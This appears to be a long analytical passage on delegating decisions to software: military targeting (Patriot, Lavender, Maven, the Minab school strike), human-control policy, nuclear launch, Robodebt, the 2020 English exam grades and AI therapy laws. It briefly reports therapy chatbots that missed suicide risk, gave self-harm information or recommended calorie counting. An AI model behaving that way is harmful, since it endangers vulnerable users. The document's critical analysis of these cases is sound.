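Militaries feel pressure to hand decisions to machines because an opponent in combat can exploit a delay, whereas a judge can usually take another week to decide a sentence. The four causes do not fully cover this pressure, since how quickly one side must decide depends on how quickly the other acts. Capability comes closest to explaining it, but a machine may react faster than any person and still be worse at telling a bomber from an airliner.

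### Weapons that fire once switched on

Navies began letting machines make some firing decisions decades ago. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began putting on its ships in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it, shoot at it and check whether to shoot again. A sailor switches the automatic mode on and can switch it off, but nobody approves each burst. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so requiring a person to approve each burst would make the gun nearly useless.

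Aegis, which coordinates a warship's radar and missiles, can also fire automatically, though crews normally make that decision. In July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, ordered his crew to shoot down what he took for an Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's recordings correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors under pressure had misread the data and told the captain that it was descending towards them.

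Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the software's criteria for that type of missile were too broad. The soldiers could have held their fire, but nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. Their training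 had also focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

Ten days later another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes an officer who told the crew to bring the launchers to ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system had misread only one sortie in 20,000, it would have raised two false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A person supervising one of these batteries could stop an engagement only if they knew it was about to happen and had some independent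 reason to doubt the display.

### Three formulas for human control

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) set the first American policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the directive in 2023, and that American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations.

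The wording requires less than it may seem to. Weapons must be "designed to allow" people to exercise judgment, so the requirement applies to the design, and a weapon can comply even if its operator never intervenes. These people are "commanders and operators", so a commander who sends out a weapon in the morning may already have exercised the judgment, even if the weapon chooses its target in the afternoon. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment. American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, and Phalanx supports their argument. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the revision was a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity.

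The Department of Defense's directive allows autonomous weapons but generally requires senior officials to review them first. It exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or cover policing and border control. The 2023 version (*DoDD 3000.09*) also added an exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only recommends targets arguably falls under that exclusion, though the laws of war still apply to the strikes that follow.

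Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 put forward in 2013. Control requires more than judgment, because a person must be able to affect what the weapon does. Article 36 wanted operators to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what it will hit, have time to intervene, and be accountable for the result. The phrase has spread beyond campaigners to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November appeal to governments. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it rules out having no human control at all, while the "appropriate" level of human judgment for a particular shot could be none.

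Requiring a human in the loop for every strike is the easiest of the three rules to check, since someone either approved the attack or did not. It would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, but any approval, however brief, would satisfy it.

| Practice | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" | A human in the loop for every strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx shoots at incoming missiles in automatic mode | Permitted | Generally permitted, since the time, place and type of target are limited | Forbidden |
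| A drone searches a large area for hours and attacks any tank it finds | Permitted after senior review | Forbidden unless the operator can foresee what it will attack and intervene in time | Forbidden |
| An officer spends 20 seconds approving a person whom software has selected | Probably outside the directive | Forbidden if the officer cannot judge the selection | Permitted |

### Lavender and the 20-second review

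The last row describes what some Israeli officers say they did in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a program called Lavender, based on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers. They said it scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had reportedly approved its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time.

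One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human". At that pace, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch hardly any of these errors, because it doesn't distinguish men listed by mistake from men listed correctly.

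The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, officers have the final say, but the accounts differ on how much examination came before it, which an approval record alone would not show.

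The case for speed is also weaker for Lavender than for Phalanx. Officers using Lavender had no incoming missile forcing them to decide within 20 seconds. They said the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets. A military may have good reasons to attack quickly, such as catching fighters before they move, but it chooses that pace itself.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used AI on a larger scale in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list possible targets by type and rank them by importance. It then suggests which unit should strike each one, with which munitions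 and from what direction. After an attack, it can assess the damage and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders could go from identifying a target to attacking it by clicking on a screen.

*Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

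These averages do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because staff work in parallel and planners prepare many targets long before a war. If 50 officers each worked 12 hours on the first day, together they could give each of 1,000 targets 36 minutes. The actual review times are not public. Officials say that people reviewed every target. In an interview quoted by Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that automation bias could turn their approval into "a mere formality".

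Accuracy alone makes it hard to explain Maven's adoption. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, but the Pentagon was already relying on it. A less accurate program can still be useful if it examines more objects. A program that recognises 60% of a million objects finds 600,000, while analysts who recognise 84% of 10,000 find 8,400. But the program also makes 400,000 errors, and someone has to catch the ones that would put a civilian building on a target list.

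Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said the tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Phalanx, a ship's gun, needs speed for a different reason, which is to keep up with a missile already in the air. Maven lets its user set a pace that the opponent must match. If the opponent also automates, both sides have less time to think and neither gains much.

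### Competing accounts of the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

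President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Israel told The Washington Post (2026) that it had no role. By 11 March, American officials were telling reporters that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault.

Those officials blamed outdated intelligence and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The school had once been part of a military base, and American maps did not show the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such outdated information shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

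Later reports made the mistake look easier to avoid. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that people had ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder describes reporting that the military had also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

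In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike on an Iranian school, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg's account of the review does not support the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, since AI was one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

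These accounts are largely compatible. A stale record could have entered a database, a program could have recommended the site because of it, and an officer could have approved the recommendation despite a warning. In that case, the question of whether a human or an AI chose the school has no single answer. The officer would have selected the target, but much of the assessment behind that choice would have come from the record and the software.

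More time alone might not have saved the school. If the site was labeled "naval base" in the officer's file, reading the file for ten minutes instead of ten seconds would have helped little. Someone needed to check the site against a recent satellite image or an ordinary online map. The building had stood there for years and would not have moved during an hour's delay. Planners may have wanted to hit many sites at once, before Iranian forces dispersed, which would have been a reason to prepare the list earlier.

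Central Command responded by tightening its targeting rules and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI for verification is sensible if the new software consults sources that the old database lacked, but it could also make officers more willing to approve whatever has passed the check. When AP (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the investigation's findings. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to *Newsweek*.

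### The UN talks of November 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

At the November conference in Geneva, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the last night. The week began with majority support for a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol.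 By two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30, members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The work is due to finish by 2028, but nobody has settled whether the result will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. Some observers want supporters to write a treaty elsewhere. That would avoid the veto, but the countries whose weapons matter most probably wouldn't join. A military that expects an opponent to automate also has reason not to bind itself alone. A bank that chooses to keep its loan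 officers does not face this worry in the same form.

### Anthropic's contract terms

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to set the limit by contract instead. Its $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, ruled out using the model in "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. It refused on the 26th, two days before the war began.

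The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days. In August a federal judge in California ruled one such designation unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, on a separate legal basis. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

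The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether machines should choose whom to kill. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. But allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision about autonomous weapons largely to the Pentagon, because its own directive permits them and it can rewrite that directive.

The disputed clause would also have reserved less for humans than it might appear to. Klare reports that the Pentagon had connected Claude to Maven in late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. A ban on autonomous warfare does not obviously forbid this use, as long as a person approves each strike. According to *The Next Web*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any,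 Claude had played at Minab. The Pentagon has since recruited other companies, including OpenAI, for the work Anthropic did, so one supplier's refusal may change who provides the software more than how the military uses it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but it is specific about which decision is reserved for humans.

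Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The main evidence of what they agreed is a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

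The narrower version would hardly restrict either army. A president ordered the war on Iran, so a human was involved in launching the operation, and that would satisfy this wording even if software had chosen all 13,000 targets. The broader version covers each decision, but "involved" is weaker than any of the three formulas because it doesn't require anyone to approve, control or even understand the strike.

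Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. China's written account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this referred to AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. An unwritten promise between rivals may still be useful if it leads to talks on details, but until it does, neither side can tell what would count as breaking it.

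### Why nuclear launch stayed reserved

One argument for automating nuclear launch is that a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine close to shore. The Soviet Union partly automated the process with Perimeter, a system in service from 1985 that could look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it had lost contact with the high command. By most accounts, it would then have passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers.

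Speed matters less in nuclear retaliation than missile flight times suggest. A ship that waits ten seconds may be unable to fire, but a country with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Perimeter system also gave leaders a reason to wait, because they no longer had to launch on a doubtful warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

A mistake here would also do far more harm than a mistake in any other decision on the list. Suppose an automatic launcher had one chance in a million each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over 50 years, or about 18,000 days, it would have a 1.8% chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. Nobody could verify that the rate was so low, because even 50 years without a false alarm would be consistent with a rate several times higher, and there are no records of real nuclear attacks on which to train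 or test the launcher.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he controlled what his superiors heard. The case shows the value of having a person who can question a warning using knowledge the system lacks, though one lucky judgment does not prove that people are reliable, and a frightened leader could make the opposite mistake.

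Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons would save almost nothing. Banks and insurers automated decisions they made by the thousand, whereas no government has decided to use a nuclear weapon since 1945. Leaders also have reason to keep such a great power for themselves. But software already helps interpret warnings of an attack, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on. The Lima statement reserves the decision to launch for humans but doesn't reserve the assessment that leads to it.

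### From Phalanx to Maven

Ships began using automatic defensive fire in 1980, but the Pentagon did not write a policy on autonomous weapons until 2012. That policy largely accepted what ships were already doing. The speed of an opponent's missiles explains this change well, because they left too little time for a person to respond, and the weapons had a limited task against mostly unmanned targets.

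Speed explains the change in target selection less well. Project Maven began in 2017 because analysts had more drone footage than they could watch, so the initial reason was workload rather than a race against an enemy. By 2026 the system was suggesting targets and weapons, although it performed much worse than human analysts in the published data. Liability did little to restrain this change. In medicine, a company accepted responsibility for the errors of the diagnostic system IDx-DR before clinics let it diagnose alone, but Maven's role grew without anyone making a comparable promise to the people its errors might kill. Formally, officers still approve every strike. If their reviews became shorter or more superficial as the lists of suggested targets grew, that part of the change happened through drift rather than a deliberate decision, and only the unpublished records could show it.

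Time pressure alone does not explain which decisions have passed from humans to machines. Machines have been used to select buildings as targets even when the choice could have waited a day for further review, while the more urgent decision to launch nuclear weapons has stayed with humans.

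## Decisions taken back from machines

Governments have cancelled automated decisions several times, even as software has taken a growing part in choosing military targets and in credit, hiring and essay scoring. In one case, the cancellation came four days after people received the results. Cancelling an automated decision did not always return it to the people who used to make it.

### Robodebt's averages

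Australia reduces many benefits when a recipient earns money, and it counts those earnings fortnight by fortnight. For years the welfare department compared the earnings recipients reported with tax office records, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. According to the royal commission's report, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, get detailed pay records from the employer before the department claimed any debt.

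The scheme later known as Robodebt, which began with a pilot in 2015, treated tax data as the main evidence of what people had earned. A Senate committee found that the department had largely handed the checking over to recipients (Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*). People who did not reply or could not find years-old payslips could receive a debt that a computer had calculated from their average income.

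The tax records showed what an employer had paid over a period of up to a year, but not how much the person had earned in each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, from a 2019 test case, sets out how the department estimated the fortnightly earnings. It added up a year's pay from the relevant employers, multiplied the total by the share of the year that the person had spent on benefits, and spread the result evenly across the fortnights in that time.

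Suppose a woman works full-time from July to December for $1,800 a fortnight. In January she goes back to studying and keeps a casual shift with the same employer for $200 a fortnight, which she reports correctly. She also receives a student benefit of $500 a fortnight, which in this simplified example falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400. She earns $26,000 over the year. She was on benefits for half of it, so the program assigns half her pay, $13,000, to those 13 fortnights, or $1,000 each.

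| Each fortnight from January to June | Actual | Program's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $200 | $1,000 |
| Earnings above $400 | $0 | $600 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $300 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $200 |

The program concludes that she received $300 too much in each of 13 fortnights and asks for $3,900. She owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, who brought the test case, had a similar experience. She had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit, and told the royal commission that the error was "really obvious" (Austaxpolicy). Averaging is reliable only if someone earns about the same every fortnight. The economist Peter Whiteford analysed the department's data and found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income (ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

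Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal, including Carney, ruled against debts calculated by averaging income. But the tribunal did not publish those rulings and the department did not challenge them in court, so human review helped only the people who appealed, and the program kept producing debts by the same method.

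Amato's case ended that in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and the Federal Court confirmed this in an order. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging and settled a class action, and that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. By Carney's count, repayments, cancelled debts and compensation, including a second settlement in 2025, have reached about A$2.4 billion for a scheme the government had expected to save money.

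The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). But an officer who averaged the woman's income by hand would have produced the same false, unlawful debt. Later versions of the scheme brought staff back into parts of the process, but averaging continued until the Amato case. Officers had protected people mainly because they asked employers for the missing facts and could do so only 20,000 times a year.

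### When a computer's decision counts as an official's

Australian social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, lists a section of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 under the heading "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". Under that section, a program's decision counts as a decision by the Secretary, the department's most senior official.

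Other Australian statutes use the same device. Under the *National Health Act 1953*, when a program acts, the responsible official "is taken to have taken the administrative action". Officials may replace the program's decision if they conclude that it is incorrect. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 more openly names the computer as a decision-maker. Its section on the *Use of computers* allows decisions by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

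These laws serve a sensible purpose by giving the affected person an official decision to appeal against and somebody to sue. This partly answers the objection, on the page attributed to IBM, that nobody can hold a computer accountable. But the laws also allow a rule to name a human decider when no human has looked at the case. Cigna at least needed a doctor's signature on its refusals, whereas an Australian department with such a clause needs none, and an official can be legally responsible for thousands of decisions without knowing that any of them were made.

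After Robodebt ended, the department still automated some decisions that suspended people's payments, rather than returning them to officials (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended regulating automation rather than banning it, with a consistent legal framework, published algorithms, a clear path to review and a body to audit automated decisions. The government said it would consider the framework and the audit body (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). Carney thinks reforms since then have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors, but have done much less to prevent a faulty system from harming many people at once.

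The income rules have also become easier for a machine to apply. Since December 2020, benefits have generally depended on when a recipient is paid, which payroll records show, rather than when they did the work. For earlier years, the High Court of Australia held in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) that if officials cannot establish when someone earned an amount, they must count it in the fortnight the person received it. Matthew Chaplin, a student with a casual job at a grocery store, lost his appeal. An old debt may therefore be lawful without timesheets if the department knows when the person was paid.

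### Officials who followed a risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved less automation. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for officials to check, partly on the basis of whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials received no explanation of why a family had been selected. They also applied the law extremely harshly. A parent who had received €10,000 in benefits might have to repay all of it if she could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the childcare costs.

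Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful demands or accusations of fraud, and many lost homes or jobs. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament exposed this after years of work. The highest administrative court stopped supporting the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The tax authority has stopped using the model.

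Officials decided on the benefit throughout and still do, so putting a person in charge of each case would have changed nothing. Carney cites research by the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester that blames failures of this kind partly on secrecy about algorithms, complicated appeals, a lack of legal aid and political pressure for strict conditions on benefits. Removing the software would fix none of these problems.

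### England's exam grades in August 2020

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams. Teachers instead predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) reports that the predictions were generous by about 12%. Ofqual, the exam regulator, therefore had exam boards adjust them with a statistical model. The model set the spread of grades for each subject in each school using the school's past results and how the 2020 pupils' earlier exam results compared with those of previous years' pupils.

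Suppose 20 pupils at a school take A-level history, an exam that universities use for admission. In recent years, 10% of the school's history pupils got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. This year's group did about as well in earlier exams as those pupils had, so the model allows 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The teachers predicted 4 As, 7 Bs, 7 Cs and 2 Ds. The model assigns grades in rank order, and seven pupils get a lower grade than their teachers predicted. The pupil ranked third gets a B however good her work was, because the model doesn't take her work into account and the school's record allows only two As.

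The model gave more weight to the teachers' predictions in small classes, and used them unchanged in the smallest, because a handful of past results is a poor guide. This was statistically reasonable, but it favoured private schools, which more often teach small classes.

Pupils got their results on 13 August. The boards had changed 41.3% of the predicted A-level grades, lowering 39.1% and raising about 2%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Teachers had predicted that 37.7% of grades would be A or A*, but only 27.6% were. Before results day, HEPI had warned in *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12* that the model might lower as many as 30% of grades.

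Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades*, reported that grades fell further for poorer pupils, though Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. Ofqual explained in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall. Better-off pupils lost more at the top grades, and poorer pupils lost more lower down. A strong pupil at a school with weak results could still lose a university place because of how earlier pupils at the school had done.

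Pupils protested, some prepared to sue, and members of the governing party complained. Scotland had already dropped its own version of the model on 11 August. On 17 August ministers and Ofqual gave way in England too, and pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The decision did go back to people this time, and teachers also set the grades in 2021 before exams returned in 2022. But the teachers' grades weren't obviously more accurate on average. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were now an A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019, and some universities had more successful applicants than places. The model had kept national standards steady but was unfair to individual students, and ministers decided they would rather let national standards slip than keep that unfairness.

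### Psychotherapy by computer

Weizenbaum put psychotherapy near the top of his list of tasks to keep from computers because he thought it required human experience that a machine could not have. In 1966, the year Weizenbaum published ELIZA, Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed their own therapy program. They imagined a single computer treating several hundred patients an hour at hospitals short of therapists. In 2026 nearly a third of Californians still lived in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

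By the 2000s, British doctors could prescribe computer programs that taught cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. A trial published in 2015 offered 691 depressed patients either ordinary care from a family doctor or the same care plus one of two programs. Four months later, 50% of patients offered one program and 49% of those offered the other were still depressed, compared with 44% of those offered ordinary care alone. The programs made no clear difference, and most patients soon stopped using them.

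Chatbots held people's attention better. In a 2017 trial with 70 students, depression eased after two weeks among those who used Woebot, a chatbot with replies written in advance by people, but not among those who received an e-book. The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that composed its own replies appeared in 2025. It tested Dartmouth College's Therabot and recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for those with access to Therabot, and by 2.6 for those on a waiting list.

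People on the waiting list received no treatment, yet they improved more than two-fifths as much as those who used Therabot. A waiting list is also an easy comparison for any therapy to beat. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and staff watched the conversations and could step in. Still, for people with no therapist available, the waiting list may be the fair comparison.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases and from tests with invented patients. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa. In an earlier trial with 700 women, Tessa had reduced worries about weight and shape. After the trial, however, its supplier added generative AI, and users found it recommending calorie counting to people who might have eating disorders. The charity withdrew Tessa within days of the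 complaints but still closed the helpline.

In 2025, researchers led by Jared Moore at Stanford tested language models and commercial therapy bots with messages that hinted at suicide or showed delusions. The bots often missed the danger, and some gave information that could have helped a person harm themselves. The same year, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

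Such cases show that serious failures occur, but not how often, or whether the same people would have been safer with nobody to talk to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a small change in how well a chatbot responds to them could affect more people than every therapy app ever tested.

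### Laws that reserve therapy

The Illinois General Assembly unanimously passed the best-known of the new laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and for analysing records, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. They must also approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

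Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. The bans vary widely. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, an app maker's survey, finds that Rhode Island copied Illinois's law almost word for word, while Tennessee only forbids advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and bars companies from selling what users tell them.

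California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, with only four votes against it in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September because he thought its restrictions were too broad. For example, it required professionals to approve routine screening results. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that he signed a law the same day barring AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians. He also vetoed protection from retaliation for clinicians who overrule an algorithm.

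Professional self-interest helped produce these laws. Associations of psychologists and family therapists and a health workers' union sponsored the California bill, and the stated aims in Illinois included protecting therapists' jobs (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025)). The safety concerns may still be valid, but this self-interest helps explain why legislators reserved therapy for humans even as trial results were improving, while Australia's benefit recipients had to go to court over a calculation that was plainly wrong.

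Such laws probably cannot reserve therapy for humans in practice. In Illinois, a company may not sell an "AI therapist" to a woman who has panic attacks at night, and her own therapist may not have a chatbot coach her between sessions, even one that has done well in a trial. Yet she can describe the attacks to a general chatbot. The Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only a "clinical or professional setting". Nevada's ban applies to systems "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, which leaves a similar gap.

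The law may lead users to switch from a specialised product to a general one. Regulation was already having some of this effect before the bans. Woebot's maker shut down its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting federal authorisation. General chatbots that were not offered as treatment did not need that authorisation.

Legislators could restrict use itself, but few want to. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the bots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He feared that it would amount to a total ban (Newsday (2025)). The law he signed instead requires platforms to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Moen counts twelve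 laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and refer suicidal users to crisis services.

Those duties apply whatever a company calls its product, so they cover conversations that licensing misses. They reserve nothing for a person except in a crisis. A licensing law can still stop a company from using a therapist's title to promote its product. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that anyone can reach in a few clicks. But such a law, as with self-diagnosis, does not cover what people seek out for themselves.

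### What it takes to reverse a decision

The exam model lasted four days and Robodebt more than four years, though Robodebt's error was much cruder. All the pupils got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the model's grade with the grade their teacher had expected. Parents and schools supported them. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time, to people who often assumed that the government must be right and were ashamed to owe it money. Only a court case showed that they had the same complaint.

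Cigna's patients also had trouble finding out that a program was involved. Mass harm seems to return a decision to humans only when the victims can find one another, or when a lawyer or journalist connects them. An organised occupation can act sooner. Therapists won their laws without any scandal on the scale of Robodebt. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's labour federation sponsored a new law against firing or disciplining workers solely on a machine's decision.

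Elections had a less direct effect. The Dutch government resigned two months before an election, which its prime minister, Mark Rutte, then won. Australia's change of government led to the royal commission, but averaging had stopped more than two years earlier because ministers expected to lose in court.

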